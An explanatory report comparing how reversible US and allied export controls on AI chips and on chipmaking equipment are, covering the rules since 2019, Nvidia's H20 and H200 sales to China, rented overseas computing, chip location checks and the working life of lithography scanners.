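# Export controls on AI chips and on chipmaking equipment: which is harder to reverse

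## What are the two kinds of control, and what does it mean to reverse one?

The United States and several of its allies restrict China's supply of AI chips, the processors used in data centres to train and run AI models. They do this in two ways, by withholding finished chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and by withholding chipmaking equipment. This equipment consists of the machines that print, etch, coat, clean and inspect silicon wafers, along with the parts, software and repair work those machines need. Official texts call the machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other large makers of these machines, have their own rules.

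Governments have tightened and loosened export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment several times since 2019, and each change brings an argument over whether it could be undone. "Harder to reverse" can mean several things, and how the two controls compare depends on which meaning is used. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how firms make chips and what the rules forbid.

### From machine to data centre

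AI chips are made from wafers, which are thin disks of silicon, in factories called fabs. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from a US think tank, making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, which add and remove material to form the wires and circuits. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists the main kinds of machine: lithography (which prints the pattern), etching, deposition (which lays down thin films), ion implantation, annealing, cleaning, and inspection. Equipment accounts for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, by IAPS's figures. A single machine costs from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million.

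Few firms can build chipmaking equipment. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the six largest by revenue: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. Roughly speaking, Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron sell machines for deposition and etching, KLA sells inspection tools, and Advantest sells testers for finished chips. ASML dominates lithography and is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It has never sold an EUV machine to China, but it has sold China machines for immersion DUV lithography, an older method that prints with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. Chinese fabs get finer features out of these older machines by printing one layer in several exposures (multi-patterning).

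TSMC of Taiwan, the leading owner of advanced fabs, makes chips to other firms' designs, as does SMIC, its partly state-owned Chinese counterpart. Nvidia designs AI chips and has TSMC make them. Huawei designs the Ascend line, China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, and has SMIC make it, but SMIC has not been the only manufacturer. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a commentary on the record of the controls, reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally procured more than 2 million chips from TSMC up to 2024.

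After the fab finishes a wafer, a packaging plant cuts it into dies, which are separate pieces of patterned silicon. The plant mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data. South Korean firms make most of the world's HBM. Even Huawei's Ascend 910B used HBM from Samsung, according to *Slaying Self-Reliance*, Rhodium Group's analysis of the December 2024 rules. Server makers then build the packaged chips into computers, which cloud companies and AI laboratories install in data centres.

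The chip control applies at the end of this chain, to the packaged processor, the computers that contain it and, since December 2024, HBM. It also applies to foreign fabs, because otherwise a Chinese firm could design its own AI chip and order it from Taiwan. The machine control applies at the beginning, to whatever goes into a Chinese fab. If a government withholds a thousand chips, China is a thousand chips short, less whatever it smuggles or makes instead. Because a machine comes earlier in the chain, withholding one deprives China of all the chips it would have helped to make in its working life, and nobody knows that number when the decision is made.

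The two controls also depend on each other. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese technology companies still want American chips in large numbers because SMIC, which is short of advanced machines, cannot make enough Huawei chips. It argues that if ASML had delivered the EUV machine a Chinese customer had ordered, SMIC would probably have bought many more and would now make more advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC. That is a lot to infer from one refused sale, and it assumes that Beijing would have provided the money and that SMIC would have had the skill. Still, it seems right that withholding chips from a country that could make good ones in bulk would achieve rather little.

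### The legal instruments

The basic instrument of export control is the licence. BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology, sorted by technical properties, and an exporter must apply for a licence before sending certain listed items to certain countries. In its October 2022 rule, on which most later rules build, BIS (2022) added entries to the list for high-performance AI chips, computers that contain them and advanced chipmaking equipment.

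How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on the policy officials use to judge applications. For most applications under the new entries, BIS adopted a "presumption of denial", which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) explains as meaning that refusal is likely unless the applicant makes a strong case that the sale will not harm US national security. The milder policy is case-by-case review. BIS can move a product from one policy to the other without changing the list, as it did for the H200 in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

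The buyer's purpose can also trigger the requirement. Since October 2022, an exporter has needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will help make chips at a Chinese fab that produces advanced ones. BIS extended the requirement to people too, so an American engineer needs a licence to repair a foreign-built machine in such a fab, even if the machine itself is outside US jurisdiction.

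The Entity List names organisations rather than goods. Exports to a listed organisation need a licence, even for items that other buyers may be able to buy without one. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change an entry, so a single department can block a reversal. A listing can also treat some items more strictly than others. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, the presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres or below, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and BIS reviewed applications for everything else case by case.

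These controls are easy to apply to goods that leave an American port, but ASML ships from the Netherlands and TSMC from Taiwan. Under an older rule, Washington could require a licence for many foreign products bound for China if US-made components made up more than 25% of their value, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over a foreign item if its maker used specified American technology or software, or if the plant that produced it, or a major component of that plant, is itself the product of such technology. Since practically every advanced fab uses American tools and software, the rule can reach nearly every advanced chip.

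BIS applied the idea to AI chips in October 2022 and to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. In December 2024 it also asserted jurisdiction over specified foreign machines that contain any American integrated circuits, so a single chip can be enough. Rhodium Group notes that BIS exempted countries that impose equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. A Dutch machine therefore needs a Dutch licence rather than an American one, as long as the US government is satisfied with how the Dutch government uses its discretion.

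Lastly, BIS can leave the published rules as they are and write privately to one company. In what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, BIS tells the company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk and that it now needs a licence for them. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", for any future export to China of its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100. The letter became public because Nvidia disclosed it to investors, in a filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

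The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) remarked soon afterwards that BIS rarely used such letters, but Miller & Chevalier, a firm that advises on trade law, has since described increasing use of them. HSF Kramer, another law firm, notes that BIS also used a letter to restrict Nvidia's H20. Under the October 2022 rule, an official may give the notice orally if a written one follows within two working days. A letter binds only the company that receives it, which can leave gaps. At the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department posted general guidance on a gap in its chip rules. Quartz (2026) reports that Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the department had already sent it a letter with the same requirement.

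### The main rules, 2019 to 2024

The current series of controls began with a sale that the Dutch government licensed in 2018, allowing ASML to sell an EUV machine worth about $150 million to a Chinese customer. Press reports identified the customer as SMIC. American officials wanted to block the sale and, according to Reuters' sources, audited the machine for US content. It fell below the 25% threshold, which left them no legal way to block the sale. They tried persuasion instead, through meetings between defence officials, a visit by the secretary of state and, in July 2019, an intelligence report given to the Dutch prime minister at the White House. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

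In October 2022, BIS issued a single rule covering both chips and chipmaking machines. A year later it issued separate rules for each, which BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) summarises along with a third rule for the Entity List. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) again covered both in a single rule.

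| Date | Finished chips | Machines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | No change | Dutch government lets ASML's EUV licence lapse | Reuters |
| December 2020 | No change | SMIC joins the Entity List; presumption of denial for items unique to production at 10 nanometres or below | Hogan Lovells |
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for high-performance AI chips and computers containing them; foreign direct product rules for AI chips, supercomputers and 28 listed Chinese organisations | Licence requirement for advanced machines, for any goods bound for advanced Chinese fabs, and for help from US persons | BIS |
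| October 2023 | New "performance density" test to catch chips designed to slip under the old limits; licences for firms with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world | More types of machine; licence requirement extended to 21 more countries under US arms embargo | BIS |
| December 2024 | New controls on HBM | 24 types of machine and 3 types of software; two new foreign direct product rules; 140 additions to the Entity List, including fabs, toolmakers and investors | BIS |

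The table leaves out bans on chip sales to single companies. The United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, from American chips in April 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. The October 2022 control was the first to cover AI chips for all of China.

American rules also took effect before allied ones. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes Chinese chipmakers buying Dutch and Japanese equipment heavily before those countries' controls took full effect. The allied controls were also narrower. Japan required export licences for 23 types of technology without naming China as a concern, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands followed the United States in claiming control over other countries' exports. The equipment controls still allow some sales to China, and ASML sells up to the limit. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026)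 reports that in April 2026 the Republican chairman of the House China Committee complained that the company planned to start shipping some of its deep-ultraviolet machines to China as early as that autumn.

From the start, in its October 2022 rule, BIS kept more control over chipmaking machines already in Chinese fabs than over AI chips already in Chinese data centres. For lawfully exported AI chips, it kept the exceptions that permit repairs and software updates without a new licence, except where a supercomputer was involved. For the newly listed machines and their software, it allowed no such exception, only one for shipments by or to the US government.

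### Four meanings of "reverse"

Reversing a control can mean lifting it, which allows sales that a government had forbidden, or restoring it later, which forbids those sales again. A control that is easy to lift is not necessarily easy to restore, and vice versa.

In the narrowest, legal sense, reversing a control means that the state that imposed it changes its rule. BIS can change its rules very quickly because export-control law exempts it from the usual duty to consult the public first. Its October 2022 entries for chipmaking machines took effect on 7 October, and it accepted public comments afterwards, until 12 December. Washington can mostly decide alone on Nvidia's chips, but for lithography machines it needs the Dutch government's cooperation or must be willing to use the foreign direct product rule against an ally.

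Changing a rule may not undo its effects, however. A government that allows sales and later regrets them can stop future shipments, but it can't take back what its exporters have already delivered. Chips keep working until they fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity. Chipmaking machines join the installed base, the stock of equipment in use in Chinese fabs, and keep producing new chips. Foreign governments can still restrict servicing, which includes repairs, spare parts, calibration and software updates. Rhodium Group calls disrupting this servicing a core priority of US negotiators, who are betting that without foreign help the yield of Chinese fabs (the share of dies that work) will fall to critically low levels. As of December 2024, it had not been established that this would happen.

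A government can also regret denying sales, because lifting the ban years later may not restore the old dependence. CSIS reports, citing Nikkei Asia, that the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American equipment from its supply chain, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to what had happened to ZTE. A customer that has done this much out of fear is unlikely to return because licence policy softens, and *Balancing the Ledger* accordingly concludes that there is "no way back" to the pre-pandemic supply chain. It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. The other CSIS study points out that Beijing set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment and had called for self-sufficiency as early as 2006, so some of the dependence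 that Washington might hope to recover was due to shrink anyway.

China can also undo a control without any decision in Washington, by making the restricted products itself. This substitution leaves the rule in place but makes it irrelevant. It would mean replacing Nvidia's processors with Ascend chips, and machines from ASML, Lam and other foreign suppliers with Chinese ones. Replacing the machines is much harder for lithography than for some other steps in chipmaking. Rhodium Group says the Chinese firms Naura and AMEC have made notable progress in certain deposition and etching tools but remain well behind the cutting edge.

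An export control can be easier to reverse than a sale made before it took effect. Suppose that ASML delivered an immersion DUV machine to a Chinese fab late in 2023, just before new Dutch export controls covering that model took effect in January 2024. The Dutch government could easily require a licence for later sales of the model, and drop the requirement again if it wished. Undoing the earlier sale would be harder, because the machine would already be in China, printing wafers. This is why, by April 2024, the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing equipment they had sold before the controls began (Fortune, 2024).

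Now suppose the Dutch lift the control some years later. The fab might place a new order the same week, because Chinese lithography lags so far behind. Or it might have fitted its production lines to Chinese machines by then and prefer not to risk a second cut-off. Nobody can tell which from the text of the rule. If a Chinese company had built an equivalent machine in the meantime, lifting the control would make little difference.

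The Dutch could still grant a licence for the EUV machine of 2019, so the refusal is as reversible in law as any other. But IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* notes that the old licence lapsed before ASML had exported any EUV machines to China, so there is no sale to regret and no machine in a Chinese fab to deny spare parts to or try to recover.

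## How fast can the supply of AI chips be cut off, and what stays behind?

Washington can stop new shipments of AI chips at once, as it did with its letter to Nvidia in August 2022, and this is the usual argument for treating chip sales as the safer concession. But a cut-off doesn't remove the chips already in Chinese data centres, so its effect depends on how many chips buyers already have and how long those chips stay useful.

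### ZTE, the H20 and the H200

The 2018 ban on ZTE did most to create the impression that Washington could shut down a Chinese company at will. On 15 April BIS barred American firms from supplying ZTE for seven years, because the company had made false statements about disciplining employees involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE needed American chips for its phones and network equipment, and on 9 May it announced that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened on its behalf. ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it.

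ZTE, though, needed new chips for every phone it sold, whereas most AI companies use the same chips for years. If the supply stops, they can't expand, but they can keep training and running models on the chips they have. ZTE's near collapse in under four weeks is therefore a poor guide to what a ban on AI chips would do to ByteDance or Alibaba.

The H20 is a closer precedent, because its supply to China was cut off, reopened and cut off again within a few months. Nvidia designed the chip to stay within the October 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence anyway, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s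 when Beijing, citing security concerns, forced local companies to stop buying them. Nvidia halted production, and finished dies sat unused at Amkor, a packaging firm.

In December 2025 Trump announced that selected Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip that earlier rules had barred. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the reasoning as managed access, meaning that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips might slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. Nvidia would bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, pay a 25% duty there and re-export them to China. The BIS rule of January 2026, which moved the H200 to case-by-case review, also required applicants to show, among other things, that American customers would not face shortages, that sales to China would not exceed half the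 volume sold in the United States, and that an independent laboratory had tested the chips.

Nvidia's H200 chips were slow to reach China after the US began licensing their sale. The Commerce Department started issuing licences in the spring, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In mid-July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible, although the group of licensed buyers was growing. ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

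Sales then picked up briefly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

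The timing of the halt suggests several possible causes. Five days before it, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. The day before it, BIS had released a new rule on overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia was also setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. Beijing was refusing most imports, which alone may explain the halt. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, but HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) still described the shipments as stopped in early December, when he was urging Congress to allow some sales to China.

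The first deliveries came about eight months after Trump's announcement, whereas the halt was already in force when Kress mentioned it. This is partly because a sale needs the consent of Washington, Beijing and Nvidia, so any one of them can stop it. The flow of chips can therefore be cut off quickly, but it is much less clear that a government can restore it quickly after changing its mind.

### Beijing's limits and the chips in Hong Kong

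For most of 2026, Chinese rather than American restrictions seem to have limited H200 sales. Nvidia said in an August securities filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales that Washington had licensed, according to HeadTopics. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* relays this report, which put the possible total at fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

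Beijing also seems to treat buying chips and importing them separately. James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (August 2026) that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. For most of the chips this meant Hong Kong, which, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't have enough electricity to run them. That is believable, because an H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts before cooling.

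In November CNA carried a Reuters report that a stockpile of about 600,000 H200s was in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

This count comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips, each chip would cost $4,000. But by the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Even at the earlier price, each chip and its share of the server cost more than $37,000. Nvidia therefore can't have booked most of the stockpile as sales in that quarter, and deliveries before July were negligible. Nvidia or an intermediary may still have owned many of the chips, or the count may be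 too high.

If it is even roughly right, the halt of 17 November came too late for the United States to decide whether the chips enter China. They have already left Taiwan and the United States, and unless Nvidia still owns them and can recall them, Beijing could approve their import without a new shipment from Nvidia. With a stockpile like this, the current flow of chips understates how many could arrive at short notice. A government might want such a stockpile before a confrontation in which it expected to lose its supply.

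Chinese buyers can also legally buy weaker chips. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Cutting off one model has little effect on those orders unless BIS also lowers the performance limits.

### What happens to a delivered chip

Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model in 2024 contains some of the best public figures on how often chips in data centres fail. Over 54 days on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s, Meta counted 148 interruptions due to faulty processors and 72 due to their high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 interruptions are equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. Some must have ended in a restart or a repair, so the share of chips lost for good was probably lower. Even if 9% of H200s failed for good each year, about 750,000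 out of a million would still work after three years.

Obsolescence matters much more. In December 2025 Tom's Hardware described the H200 as one generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Eleven months later The Straits Times called it two generations behind, because Nvidia had released its Rubin family. An H200 still computes as much as before, but a rival who can buy Rubin chips pulls further ahead with every delivery.

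Suppose that Nvidia delivers one million H200s to China and sales then stop. If this stock stays the same while the rival's total computing capacity multiplies by *g* each year, the ratio of the stock to that capacity falls to 1/*g*ᵗ of its starting value after *t* years. With *g* = 2.5, the ratio falls to 40% of its starting value after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three. If the million chips were equal to a tenth of the rival's capacity at the start, they would be equal to 1.6% of it two years later.

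The result depends heavily on *g*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. An earlier estimate of Epoch's, for Nvidia chips alone since 2019, was 2.3-fold. For a deliberately slow case, one can take the revenue that Nvidia books through its Singapore subsidiary, which Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* says rose 72% in 2025, and assume that capacity grows no faster than such spending. (In reality each new generation of chips does more computing per dollar.)

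| Yearly growth of rival capacity | Basis | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.72-fold | Nvidia's Singapore revenue, 2025 | 58% | 34% | 20% | 15 months |
| 2.3-fold | Epoch AI, Nvidia chips since 2019 | 43% | 19% | 8.2% | 10 months |
| 2.5-fold | Illustration | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 9 months |
| 3.3-fold | Epoch AI, all AI chips since 2022 | 30% | 9.2% | 2.8% | 7 months |

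At Epoch's more recent growth rate, a stock of chips loses half its relative weight in about seven months. Including the 9% failure rate only lowers the weight left after three years from 2.8% to 2.1% of the original. The main uncertainty is the growth rate, because 3.3-fold growth a year means 36-fold growth over three years, which a shortage of electricity or money could easily prevent. In the slow case, a fifth of the original weight is left after three years. Epoch's figures cover the whole world, so applying them to the United States assumes that American capacity grows about as fast as everyone else's.

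The table is less reassuring than it may look, because it measures relative position, which doesn't matter for every use of AI chips. A million H200s can train the same model in 2029 that they could train in 2026, and they can probably run better ones, since software improves. If the worry is that China might reach some fixed capability, such as a tool for breaking into computer networks, the growth of American data centres doesn't reduce what the chips already in China can do, though it may help with defence.

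Old chips lose value when buyers can get new ones, so a cut-off also slows that loss within China. CNA reports that H200 server prices have tripled, as one would expect if buyers saw the chip as scarce and still useful. It also reports that servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China, are on offer for more than 20 million yuan each. These are asking prices from a single source in an unofficial market, but they seem too high for obsolete hardware.

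The number of chips left behind depends on how long a government waits before it acts. At a steady million chips a year, each month of delay adds about 83,000. Chips can also keep arriving after a decision. The BIS rule of November 2026 lets shipments already on their way at publication go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That grace period seems minor compared with the months Washington may spend deciding whether to stop sales.

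### Rented chips

Chinese companies can use AI chips without owning them or bringing them into China, by renting time over the internet on chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says this business grew as American rules tightened, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) puts remote data centres at about 24% of China's AI computing capacity. It doesn't name the research behind the figure, which is best taken as a sign that the share is substantial.

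Access to rented chips can be cut off much faster than access to owned ones. When an operator closes a customer's account, the customer loses the use of old chips as well as new ones. The hardware stays outside China, and the operator can rent it to someone else. The customer keeps any models it has already trained and can copy them onto chips at home, but renting leaves it with no stock of chips to fall back on.

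Until November 2026, however, the United States had no clear rule that would force an operator to close the account. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. Its October 2023 rule forbade unlicensed exports of AI chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not mention renting. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned anyone supplying AI chips to a cloud company that training models for Chinese firms was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. Operators could take on Chinese customers as long as they saw no such use.

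The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, came out on 16 November 2026 and was due to take effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the arrangement is reported.

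BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of a chip's computing power, summed over all the chips involved. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this is about 750 H100s or H200s. A million H200s would be more than 1,300 times the limit. Splitting an order among several sites doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, and renting through a middleman doesn't avoid it either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies, and that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a customer won't disclose enough about its own clients.

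The rule also covers chips already installed, which matters most for reversibility. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorisation even if nobody moves the machine. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 H200s in 2025 and has so far rented them to local banks. It would need a licence to lease 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI laboratory in December 2026, because that exceeds the limit, but not to lease 500, provided it has no linked sites serving Chinese companies. If the laboratory had instead been renting 1,000 chips since before the rule came out, the operator would need to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to keep serving it.

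It is uncertain how well this will hold up. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would give relief from. BIS had also backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and Congress hasn't passed it. BIS now says some renting was always illegal. According to WilmerHale, it believes existing law covers cases where a Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges violators to report themselves. According to an article in National Law Review, this will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

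A foreign operator that carries on without a licence risks restrictions on its future imports of American chips, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS can also put it on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed on 25 November. Both are threats to future supply, so they should work better on a company that plans to expand than on one that already has all the chips it needs. Local governments could help make operators comply. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

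The rule was holding up new capacity within a week of taking effect. Reuters' *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. However, the rule only requires a licence for those countries and Brazil, and it exempts recipients with American parent companies that meet the reporting requirements. One cloud executive quoted by Engadget complained that nobody knew how to apply for the 90-day licences. In Singapore, lenders stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a company that had planned to lease capacity to ByteDance, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*. These effects all concern chips that operators had yet to install or finance. It will only become clear whether Chinese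 companies lose the chips they already rent as the February deadline approaches, and BIS could still license much of the business.

### Locating chips and switching them off

A government can't undo a delivery of chips without knowing where they are, and Nvidia often doesn't know. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China by some "customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In Malaysia, Nvidia suspended shipments to Megaspeed after that company refused to open certain boxes at one site, Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports.

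Location verification would replace such visits with a check over the internet. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

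Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could show which country a chip was operating in, and it offers the feature to customers as an option, according to Reuters. It has opposed making such checks compulsory, which the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would do. An optional check is likely to miss the chips that matter most, since a smuggler has no reason to switch it on. Even a compulsory check would catch only diverted chips. It would not help against renting, because rented chips are in their declared location, and it would reveal nothing new about H200s that Nvidia has lawfully delivered to a known Chinese address.

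Remote disabling would let the US cut off chips that China already owns. If Nvidia had sold China a million chips that each needed a new signed permit from Nvidia every 90 days to keep working, and Washington ordered it to issue no more permits, all of them would stop working within three months. How fast the chips age would then hardly matter, because owned chips would be about as easy to cut off as rented ones.

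No such chip is publicly known to be on sale. Nvidia stated in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned it about the H20, that its processors contain no kill switches or back doors. A permit system would also have to withstand tampering by an owner with physical possession of the chip, years to work on it and a government's resources. Beijing turned away the H20 over security concerns, so it seems unlikely to admit large numbers of chips that the United States is known to be able to switch off. The feature would be more practical in Southeast Asian data centres, where operators might accept it as a condition of a licence.

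Washington has a weaker option for the H200s already in China: it could withdraw the exceptions that let Nvidia repair and update lawfully exported chips. Failures would then be harder to fix and new software harder to get, but working chips would continue to run with the software they have.

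## How many chips can a machine make after it has been sold?

A delivered machine, unlike a delivered chip, keeps adding to China's supply. After three years, a single shipment of 100,000 AI chips is still 100,000 chips at most, while a machine that makes 100,000 a year has made 300,000. If a rival's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the shipment's size relative to that capacity falls to 6.4% of its starting value over those three years, while the machine's total output is about 19% of that starting value. The machine's owner can also switch production to better chip designs.

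How much this matters depends on how long machines last. Fabs can run for decades. In 2022, according to Stratechery's *Chips and China*, TSMC was still operating a fab it had built in 1990, and seven of its 26 fabs were more than 20 years old. A fab costs billions to build, but each extra wafer costs little to make, so once the owner has written off the equipment, nearly all the revenue is profit. This gives owners a reason to keep old machines running, and export controls add to it because owners may not be able to buy replacements.

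The evidence on lithography machines, which engineers call scanners, is less direct, since an old fab may have replaced its scanners several times. The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 immersion DUV scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. Tom's Hardware's summary of the CTS report, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, notes that used scanners of the main model are readily available, which suggests that they still work when their first owners no longer need them. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, puts the number operating in China at about 350. If the two figures are independent, hardly any of these scanners have gone out of use in 14 years. Ten years seems a cautious estimate of the working life of a scanner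 in good repair, and twenty a plausible one.

A scanner stays at the leading edge for a much shorter time. TSMC introduced 7-nanometre chips in 2018, 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and 3-nanometre chips in 2022. An obsolete scanner can still print chips, but @lithos_graphein argues from this pace that "time is Washington's friend", since whatever China prints on its present scanners will become obsolete. That is a fair point about China's relative position.

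### Making 7-nanometre-class chips with immersion scanners

The smallest feature a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly *k* × λ ÷ NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. Immersion scanners use light of 193 nanometres, and the water between lens and wafer raises NA to 1.35, so their theoretical limit is just under 36 nanometres. In practice these scanners reach 38 nanometres, compared with 57 for the same light without water, according to Lu in *US export controls might be rolled out in stages*.

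A line 38 nanometres wide needs a gap of the same width beside it, so the pattern repeats every 76 nanometres. "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips rather than a measurement, but the finest wiring in such chips repeats about every 40 nanometres. A single exposure is therefore too coarse by a factor of nearly two. A fab can get around this as follows:

1. A coating machine covers the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, on top of a harder layer.
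2. The scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and prints every second line.
3. A developer washes away the exposed resist, and an etching machine cuts the lines into the hard layer.
4. The fab coats the wafer again, and the scanner prints the missing lines in the gaps, using a second mask.
5. After another round of etching, the hard layer holds lines twice as close together as one exposure could print, and the fab transfers them to the material below.

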